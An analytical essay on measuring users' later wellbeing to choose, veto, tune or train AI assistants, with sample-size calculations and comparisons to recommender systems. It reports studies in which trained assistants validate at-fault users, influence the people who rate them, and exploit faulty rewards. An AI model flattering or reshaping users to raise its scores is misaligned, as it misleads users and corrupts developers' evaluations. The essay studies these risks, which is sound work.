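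If the assistant can't tell who is susceptible, training may change how it treats everyone. In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the emotional reactions of simulated users, some of whom privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. They tested the trained model on 1,000 Reddit posts in which people asked whether they were to blame in a dispute.

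Before training, the model cleared about 34% of the posters whom other Reddit users had judged to be at fault. This figure rose by three to four points for every ten percentage points that the researchers added to the share of validation-seeking users, and did not rise when training included no such users. Asking the model to tell them if they were wrong did not measurably protect posters at fault. The figure rose by 11 points among those who asked and by 13 points among those who made no request. When the researchers stated each user's goal during training, the model went back to targeting, and cleared at least 96% of the posters who wanted validation, whether or not they were at fault.

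Both experiments used fairly small models and simulated users, so the percentages may not carry over to a commercial assistant. The experiments do suggest that it matters who answers a wellbeing survey. If users who like validation answer more often than others, their preferences will have more influence on training and on which version wins an A/B test.

### Why no score is neutral

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, explain why it is difficult to solve the problem with a better question if the assistant can change the person who answers. They start from the usual mathematical model of reinforcement learning and let the person's reward function, the rule by which the person judges what happens, change over time, including in response to the assistant's actions.

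In the paper's main example, an AI system can expose a man called Bob to conspiracy theories. He rates the content −100 the first time, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and from then on he rates the same content +100. If the system adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them, influencing him scores better than not influencing him from the third step onward. If only his final judgement counts, influencing him scores better after a single step. A questionnaire at the end of the month resembles this second case, because the assistant has already influenced the person who answers it.

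Relying on Bob's original views also causes problems. If he started out as a conspiracy theorist, the system would keep him one even if he later began to have doubts. In another example, Derek dreams of being a poet but would hate the life. An assistant that served only his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there even though he was unhappy.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives. Each either rewards influence that people might not want or is too cautious to be practical. The most cautious one allows the assistant to act only if the person would prefer the result to having no assistant, whatever views they might come to hold. In Bob's case, that rules out everything except doing nothing.

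A longer measurement period discourages influence such as clickbait, which gets attention at first but reduces trust later. It also rewards influence that takes weeks to work. Choosing among versions has the same problem, because the users being influenced also supply the scores. It only selects from fewer ways of influencing them than training on responses does.

Carroll and colleagues don't conclude that the problem is hopeless. They point out that people often help one another in acceptable ways without a theory of whose preferences should count.

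### Can a few bits of selection favour a sophisticated strategy?

Choosing among versions can favour one that already has a strategy for managing what users report, even if the 2.3 bits in a choice among five versions are too few to build an elaborate strategy. In the earlier example of five versions with a true spread of 0.02 SD and 10,000 users each, suppose one version also raises reports by 0.05 SD without helping anyone. The developer would choose it about 84% of the time, compared with 20% if choosing at random.

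Candidates could pick up such habits from training on users' approval. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for ones that might distort users' beliefs, replace their value judgements or lead them to act against their own values. Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm received a thumbs-up more often than average. A developer who trained on these ratings would reward the behaviour.

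There is less evidence that ordinary training makes the behaviour more common. Sharma and colleagues used a standard reward model to pick the best of up to 32 replies to prompts designed to bring out the behaviour. The share of harmful replies changed little. A candidate trained this way might keep whatever tendency it started with.

Judging by the ratings, a later wellbeing questionnaire would probably be better at detecting actions that users regret than false beliefs that they are happy with. Users gave ratings well below average when they showed signs of having acted against their own values, for example by sending a message the assistant had written and regretting it. Ratings were above average among users who had adopted false beliefs, most of whom still held those beliefs.

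### Checks that a developer could run

A developer could use anchoring vignettes to test whether users' standards have changed. Users would rate their own lives and the life of a fictional person, such as Maria, who sleeps badly two nights a week and sees friends once a month. If one version's users end the month rating their own lives 0.2 points higher than another version's users do, but also rate Maria's life 0.2 points higher, they have probably lowered their standards. The method assumes that people judge Maria's life by the same standards as their own, so it would miss an assistant that only made users rate their own lives more leniently.

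The researchers who coined the term "response shift" proposed another check, the then-test. At the end, people rate both how they are now and how they were at the start, so that they judge both by the same standard. But the then-test depends on memory, and an assistant that persuaded users that their lives used to be terrible would appear to have helped them.

To test whether users answer to please the assistant, a developer could send half of the questionnaires from the assistant and half from an independent survey company that doesn't mention it. If a version scores higher than the others only on the questionnaires sent by the assistant, its users are probably answering to please it.

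Reports from friends or relatives largely avoid both problems, but they can still be biased if users repeat to their friends what the assistant has told them.

Behavioural records, such as sleep measured by a watch or days off sick, don't depend on anyone's opinion. Users would have to agree to share these records, which cover only part of wellbeing. For example, a record of time spent with other people would not have shown the lower social satisfaction that Ibrahim and colleagues found among users of the sycophantic version.

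None of these checks solves the problem of unhappy users leaving unless the developer also follows up with those who left. A random sample is enough. If 20% of a version's users don't answer, phoning a random 500 of them would estimate the average for the whole missing group. If all 500 answered, this would add an error of only about 0.01 SD to the version's overall average. Predicting the missing scores from users' starting questionnaires is cheaper, but it would not detect unhappiness that the assistant itself had caused.

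A follow-up after people stop using the assistant can show whether a gain lasts. *Effectiveness of Topic-Based Chatbots on Mental Health Self-Care and Mental Well-Being* (Tong, Wong and colleagues, 2025) compared 140 people in Hong Kong who were given a series of scripted chatbots over ten days with 145 people on a waiting list. Just after the ten days, wellbeing and depressive symptoms had improved in the chatbot group, but by the later follow-up the two groups no longer differed significantly.

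Real help can wear off, so a gain that fades is not necessarily false, and a false one may last. *When LLMs Manipulate* (2026) reports that some effects of manipulative replies on people's behaviour were still present a week later, so a break of a few days may be too short for such effects to fade. People may also feel worse for a while only because they miss the assistant, as users of the warm versions did in the steering trial. A developer could therefore survey users several times after they stop using the assistant and compare them with a randomly chosen group who kept using the same version.

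## Is choosing among a few versions the only feasible use?

Besides choosing among finished versions, a developer could use users' later wellbeing to block releases, tune a setting or test written guidelines. These uses would need about as many follow-ups as choosing among five versions. Training on later wellbeing is harder, but recommender systems have learned from one delayed outcome, users' return to an app, and their success helps show what training on wellbeing would require.

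### Blocking releases that may do harm

A release veto compares the current version with its proposed replacement. The developer could block only replacements that do significantly worse, but with a small survey, many harmful ones would pass. With 500 users per version, the developer would miss a 0.10 SD loss in wellbeing about 65% of the time.

A non-inferiority test requires the developer to show that the new version is not unacceptably worse than the old one. The developer sets a margin in advance, which is the largest loss it would accept, and releases the new version only if the whole 95% confidence interval for the difference lies above that loss. With a margin of 0.05 SD and 6,280 users per version, an equally good version has an 80% chance of passing. With 500 users per version, the chance is only 12%, so a developer that surveys too few people will block good updates rather than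 release bad ones. A margin of 0.02 SD requires 39,250 users per version for the same 80% chance.

Statistics can't determine the margin. If 15% of users are below some cutoff for poor wellbeing, a loss of 0.05 SD would push about 1.2 million more below it for every 100 million users. The company has to decide whether an update's other benefits could justify that.

Small losses can also add up. Twelve monthly updates that each lower wellbeing by 0.04 SD would leave users almost half an SD worse off, although each loss was within the margin. With 6,280 users per version, such an update would pass only 8% of the time, but with 2 million it would almost always pass, because the survey would be precise enough to show that the loss was just inside the margin. To prevent this, the developer could keep a small group of users on one old version and compare every release with that version too.

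An acceptable average can hide harm to some users. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest penalized recommendations that users opened and left within a second. Overall results for the home page improved, but longer measurement showed retention and engagement trending downwards among less active users. The team cut the threshold to half a second for those users and adjusted the strength of the penalty. In a month-long test, the trends were then positive for both less active and more active users. A wellbeing veto would need similar checks, with enough people in each group to test it separately.

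### Tuning a few settings

A developer can vary one setting in small steps and fit a curve to the results. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* did this with warmth, which the researchers controlled through the strength of a steering vector. They fitted curves that could rise, level off and fall, and found that both the assistant's appeal and users' attachment to it peaked at moderate warmth. A preliminary study with 297 people had confirmed that increasing the strength made the model steadily warmer with little loss of coherence. The researchers also placed other companies' models on the same scale, and the median model released in 2025 was about as warm as the steered model at a strength of +0.28.

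A curve can identify a good setting that nobody tested. Suppose that the best strength for wellbeing is +0.3, and that any other strength costs

0.05 SD × (distance from the best strength)².

If the developer tests strengths of −1, −0.5, 0, +0.5 and +1, the best of these is +0.5, which gives a result 0.002 SD below the true peak. With 50,000 users spread over the same five strengths, a fitted curve would typically place the peak within about 0.09 of the true one, which reduces the shortfall to only 0.0004 SD. With 10,000 users, the standard error of the curve's bend would be nearly half as large as the bend itself, so the fitted peak could be far off.

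Each added setting makes the curve more complicated, because settings can affect one another. For example, candour might help only when the assistant is also warm. A curve of this kind has 3 coefficients for one setting, 10 for three settings and 66 for ten.

Choosing among a few warmth settings limits how far optimization can go wrong, because changing the warmth can't produce new ways to raise the score. It can still favour a setting that makes people rate their wellbeing more generously. And if half of users do best with a cool assistant and half with a warm one, it can select a middle setting that suits neither group.

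Tuning warmth may also do little for users' wellbeing. Kirk and colleagues found almost no difference in emotional health between the warm and cold versions, so wellbeing hardly depended on warmth unless the best setting was somewhere in the middle. If the true curve of wellbeing against warmth is flat, the peak of the fitted curve is mostly noise, and the developer should leave the setting where it is.

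### Giving each user a slightly altered model

With evolution strategies, each user keeps a slightly altered model for the whole month, and the developer then combines the alterations according to how each user did. Until recently, most researchers thought this method impractical for large language models, which have billions of weights. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) showed in *Evolution Strategies at Scale* that it could work. At each step, they made 30 copies of a model, each with small random changes to all its weights, scored the copies on arithmetic puzzles, and combined the changes according to their scores. After 500 steps, accuracy across seven models with up to 8 billion parameters had risen by an average of 36 percentage points, compared with 21 for GRPO with the same number of scored attempts.

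Later results are less one-sided. In *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that GRPO improved single-try accuracy more than evolution strategies did, but evolution strategies did better when the model had 16 or 32 tries at each problem. They also found that larger models need fewer copies. *EGGROLL, Unrolled* (2026) studies a kind of alteration that needs fewer computing resources, on models with up to 14 billion parameters. This would help a company that had to run many different copies at once.

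In all this work, rewards were immediate because a program could check each answer as soon as the model wrote it. Qiu and colleagues scored 15,000 altered copies this way. If each of their 500 steps had taken a month, training would have taken almost 42 years. A developer who waited a month per step to measure wellbeing could take only about 12 steps a year, so each step would have to improve the model much more.

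Wellbeing is also a much noisier reward. Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, derive a formula for how noise slows each step. If s is the spread of the copies' real effects and c is the chance error in each copy's score, then

share of the noise-free gain = s ÷ √(s² + c²).

With a spread of 0.05 SD, a step achieves 5% of the noise-free gain if each copy has one user, 71% if each has 400, and 98% if each has 10,000. But if the total number of users is fixed, more users per copy means fewer copies, so more of the model's movement is drift. Giving every user a different copy produces the best-aimed step, which requires the 400 × D users of the earlier idealized calculation, where D is the number of directions in which behaviour varies.

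Dailey and colleagues estimate that a model with 7 billion parameters, trained with 30 copies, drifts about 15,000 times as far in irrelevant directions as it moves in the useful one. The model still gets better at its task, and Ba and colleagues found that other abilities mostly survived under suitable settings. Before releasing such a model, a developer would also have to check that the drift had not weakened its safety training.

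A more serious difficulty is the effect on people in the experiment. Dailey and colleagues found that in training on Sudoku and arithmetic puzzles, almost every altered copy eventually did worse than the original, even though combining the copies kept improving the original. With smaller alterations, some copies did better, but noise hid the differences between copies and progress slowed. If training on wellbeing followed the same pattern, almost everyone in the experiment would have a worse assistant than the current one, for the benefit of later users.

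Their model also gives the size of this cost. When the alterations are the size that produces the most progress, the average copy falls short of the original by

c × √(r ÷ 2),

where r is roughly the number of directions in which alterations do harm. If r is 50, the shortfall is 0.05 SD with 10,000 users per copy and 0.5 SD with 100. Giving every user a different copy would aim the step best, but it would also call for the largest and most harmful alterations. A responsible developer would use smaller ones and accept slower progress.

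Combining copies achieves more than choosing one. Dailey and colleagues improved the model by moving it only in the direction of the best of 30 copies, but it improved clearly more when they combined all 30.

Evolution strategies may also be less prone to exploiting a faulty reward. Qiu and colleagues rewarded a model for answers close in length to the shortest correct one, without checking whether they were correct. Models trained using GRPO with little or no KL penalty sometimes produced short strings of meaningless symbols, while those trained using evolution strategies reached similar rewards without doing so. The researchers suggest that evolution strategies favour changes that still score well when the weights shift slightly, and that tricks rarely do. The test was small, with two training prompts and eight test questions. Even if the explanation is right, the method would offer little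 protection against a trick that still works after such shifts, such as an encouraging message just before the survey.

*Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) finds that coarse rewards, such as right or wrong, require more copies than finer ones. A questionnaire average is fine-grained, so for wellbeing the larger problems are noise and the number of directions in which the weights can change. *Hyper-ES* (2026) argues that random changes to billions of weights are almost always irrelevant to the goal, and that the search should cover only a few directions that matter. A developer could do this by altering only traits such as warmth, candour and the length of replies.

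### Training a model to predict the outcome

A developer could train a model on past outcomes to predict a user's later wellbeing, then use its predictions as the reward. The predictor can score a response immediately, so one set of follow-ups can support many training steps. Luck in users' lives also no longer affects each score.

Developers need far fewer wellbeing outcomes only if the assistant affects wellbeing through something they can measure early. Suppose an assistant improves wellbeing entirely by getting people to talk to a friend the next day. A better version raises this contact by 0.2 SD, and each SD of contact raises wellbeing a month later by 0.25 SD, so the better version raises wellbeing by 0.05 SD. With about 10,000 follow-ups, the developer could measure the link between contact and wellbeing to within about 0.01. After that, the developer could compare versions by next-day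 contact with 393 users each, instead of the 6,280 each needed to compare them by wellbeing.

This saving depends on two assumptions that the follow-ups alone cannot confirm. Contact must cause the improvement, not just be more common among people who were already doing well, and the assistant must affect wellbeing only through contact. Once contact becomes the reward, the assistant might raise it by nagging people to send messages that do them no good. The predictor would then be a flawed proxy, like Meta's model of love reactions, which rewarded the assistant for saying goodbye.

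Recommender systems show both the promise and the difficulty of early signals. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) reports an A/B test of a system that recommends newly released shows. The system used partial results to update its estimate of how much people would listen to or watch a show, rather than waiting 60 days to find out. Its recommendations led to more activity over 60 days per display of a recent show. The researchers wrote up the test six months later, when they could check the early estimates against the real outcomes.

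At Pinterest, Wang and colleagues looked for behaviour that predicted which rarely active users would become regular ones, as about 4% did. Using roughly 1,000 candidate signals, they trained a model that, given one user who became regular and one who did not, correctly identified which was which 65–70% of the time. Some signals reversed when the researchers adjusted for how much each user had looked at. For example, clicking on more pins seemed to predict regular use, but clicking more often per pin seen predicted the opposite. A developer who trained on the unadjusted signal could have made the product worse.

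The team therefore used the predictor only to select signals, and A/B tested each one before adopting it. Rewarding recommendations that led to further saves, downloads and similar actions raised weekly users by 0.1%. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) describes another early signal at Pinterest, the predicted chance that a user will save an item and come back to it.

### Testing guidelines before training on them

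Developers can also check written guidelines against users' later wellbeing, then use those guidelines to direct training. A guideline might be to invite users to consider the other person's point of view, or to comfort them without endorsing their version of events. Anderson and colleagues list both behaviors among the per-turn markers that someone would first have to validate.

The developer can test ten guidelines at once by switching each one on for a random half of users, independently of the others. Because every user helps to test all ten, finding an effect of 0.05 SD takes 12,560 users in total, the same as for a single guideline, provided the guidelines do not strongly affect one another. Testing ten guidelines also makes it more likely that at least one useless guideline will pass by luck. Keeping that chance to about 5% requires a stricter threshold, which raises the total to around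 21,300 users.

The developer would then train the assistant on the guidelines that helped, using another model to score whether each response follows them. The outcomes supply only about one bit of information per guideline, and the questionnaire can still serve as an independent check on the trained assistant.

No published work has carried out this whole procedure for wellbeing. The closest evidence is Ibrahim and colleagues' trial of sycophantic, neutral and challenging assistant versions, which suggests that a guideline about offering several perspectives could be worth testing.

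The weak point is training the assistant on the guideline. A scoring model may reward stock phrases that sound like perspective-taking, and the assistant may learn to use a helpful habit where it does not belong. For example, inviting a user to see the other side could help after a quarrel with a colleague but do harm after an assault. The developer should therefore also put the trained version through the release veto.

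### Recommender systems trained on users' return

The best counterexample to the claim that choosing among a few versions is the only feasible use comes from Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app. *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (Cai, Zuo and colleagues, 2023) describes training the app's recommender directly on how soon users came back.

When a user requests more videos, eight models predict how the user will react to each candidate video, for example by watching it for a long time, liking it or following its creator. The app multiplies each prediction by a weight, adds the results and shows the six videos with the highest totals. Companies often search for good weights by trying many sets and keeping the best. The researchers instead trained a policy that uses the user's profile and recent behaviour to choose all eight weights, each between 0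 and 4, at every request.

The reward was based on the time between a user leaving the app and reopening it, with shorter gaps scoring higher. A critic learned to predict the total of all future gaps, weighting each gap 5% less than the one before. There was no discount within a session, so the first request got as much credit for the user's return as the last.

Much of the method dealt with noise, bias and delay:

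- The researchers divided each gap by a prediction of how long that user would stay away, which removed some of the variation that had nothing to do with the recommendations.
- They trained separate policies for very active and less active users, so that the active ones would not dominate.
- By the time a reward arrived, the policy had often changed, so they gave less weight to choices that no longer matched it.
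- They added immediate rewards for watch time, likes and similar reactions, along with a bonus for exploring unfamiliar situations.

In a live test, users were randomly assigned to either the new policy or a standard search for good weights. After about 100 days, users of the new policy opened the app 0.45% more often, and the number of daily users was 0.2% higher. Next-day retention was 0.053% higher and seven-day retention 0.063% higher. The company then kept the system in use.

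The live gains can't all be credited to the delayed reward, because the policy gave the immediate rewards equal weight. In a simulation based on public Kuaishou data, however, training on the delayed outcome was useful by itself. Next-day retention was 58.7% with the standard search, 60.1% when the policy learned from return times alone, and 61.8% with the full method.

Work on this approach has continued. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) applies reinforcement learning to the long-run relationship between viewers and creators. In a test on 20% of Kuaishou's short-video users in late 2024, the method raised weekly retention by 0.021%. *SWIM* (2026) uses outcomes across a session to train the model that chooses between whole lists of videos. In a week-long test on 5% of traffic, it raised a seven-day retention measure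 by 0.048%, with a confidence interval from 0.01% to 0.09%.

These effects would be very hard to detect with a questionnaire. If about 80% of users return the next day, a 0.053% rise in retention is roughly 0.001 SD. Detecting an effect of that size on wellbeing would take around 10 million completed questionnaires per version. Kuaishou can detect such a small change in retention because its app has over 400 million daily users and automatically records whether each one returns. It therefore has data even on users who stay away, whereas a survey has no answers from users who ignore it.

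The delay was also short, from a few hours to a few days. In the simulation, users came back after about two days on average, so each user would provide around 15 outcomes a month, compared with one from a monthly questionnaire. The policy also had only eight numbers to choose, while an assistant chooses every word of its replies.

Even within Kuaishou, these conditions do not hold everywhere. In *SaFRO*, Zhou, Dai and colleagues (2026) tried to improve the app's search function, where positive reactions are about a tenth as frequent as in the main feed and records of users' behaviour are roughly a hundredth as long. They considered it too hard to trace retention to particular search results, so their reward combined next-day retention with two quicker signals: whether users had to rephrase a search and how soon they searched again. They report that this improved retention in live tests.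 At Pinterest, Wang and colleagues also avoided training on retention directly, because they considered it too sparse, delayed and hard to attribute.

Surveyed wellbeing is not logged automatically or available quickly, and no short-term signal is a reliable guide to it. At Kuaishou, immediate reactions and quick returns to the app went together, so rewarding one helped with the other. Rewarding an assistant for users' immediate approval can favour flattery that leaves them worse off.

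A developer can, however, make the action space small. Suppose a policy controls eight settings, such as warmth, candour and length, while the rest of the assistant stays fixed. If the policy shifts them in the same way for everyone, D is 8. The idealized calculation then gives 3,200 users per training step if each user's settings stay the same all month, or 960,000 if they vary independently at every response. Both are well below the 10 million follow-ups in the running example. D is larger if the best settings depend on the user and the topic. In either case, the developer would still get only about 12 rounds of outcomes a year.

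### Which uses are feasible

The table compares the options for effects of about 0.05 SD, except for the choice among five versions, which uses the earlier assumption of a 0.02 SD spread.

| Use | What varies | Follow-ups needed | Nearest evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice among five versions | Finished versions | 50,000 | Trials of steered and sycophantic versions | Cannot improve on the best candidate |
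| Release veto | Old or new version | 12,560 | Retention checks on recommenders | Small losses add up |
| Tuning one setting | Strength of one trait | 50,000 | Five-strength steering trial | The curve may be flat |
| Testing ten guidelines | Each guideline on or off | 21,300 | Trial of sycophantic and challenging versions | Training may exaggerate a good rule |
| Outcome predictor | Any response, scored by a model | 10,000 or more, if an early signal carries the effect | Recommenders that use early signals | The predictor becomes the target |
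| Evolution strategies | Each user's copy of the model | 400 × D per step | Puzzles and mathematics with immediate rewards | Test users may get worse assistants |
| Per-response training | Every response | 120,000 × D per step | Recommenders with a few adjustable weights | Too noisy when D is large |

For the two kinds of training that use real outcomes, the number of follow-ups needed is proportional to D and inversely proportional to the square of the effect. The next table shows the largest D for which a step would be reasonably well aimed, with a squared cosine of one half.

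| Follow-ups | Effect (SD) | Largest D, consistent assistants | Largest D, independent responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 0.05 | 125 | below 1 |
| 1 million | 0.05 | 2,500 | 8 |
| 10 million | 0.05 | 25,000 | 83 |
| 10 million | 0.02 | 4,000 | 13 |
| 10 million | 0.005 | 250 | below 1 |

The true D for wellbeing could be small. *Neural Thickets* (2026) reviews evidence that fine-tuning often succeeds even when it can change a model in only a few directions. In one study it reviews, a model learned mathematical reasoning through changes to 13 parameters. If 13 directions were enough for wellbeing, 10 million follow-ups could support even per-response training at an effect of 0.02 SD. But the best way to help may differ between a grieving user and a lonely one, which would add directions.

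With tens of thousands of follow-ups, a developer can choose versions, run a veto, tune a setting and test guidelines. With millions, it could also train a few broad traits if each affects wellbeing by at least a few hundredths of an SD. If thousands of habits matter, as they might when an assistant can vary everything it writes, even 10 million follow-ups are too few for per-response training. Keeping each user's assistant consistent would make it feasible to train that many habits, but some people would have a worse assistant for a month.
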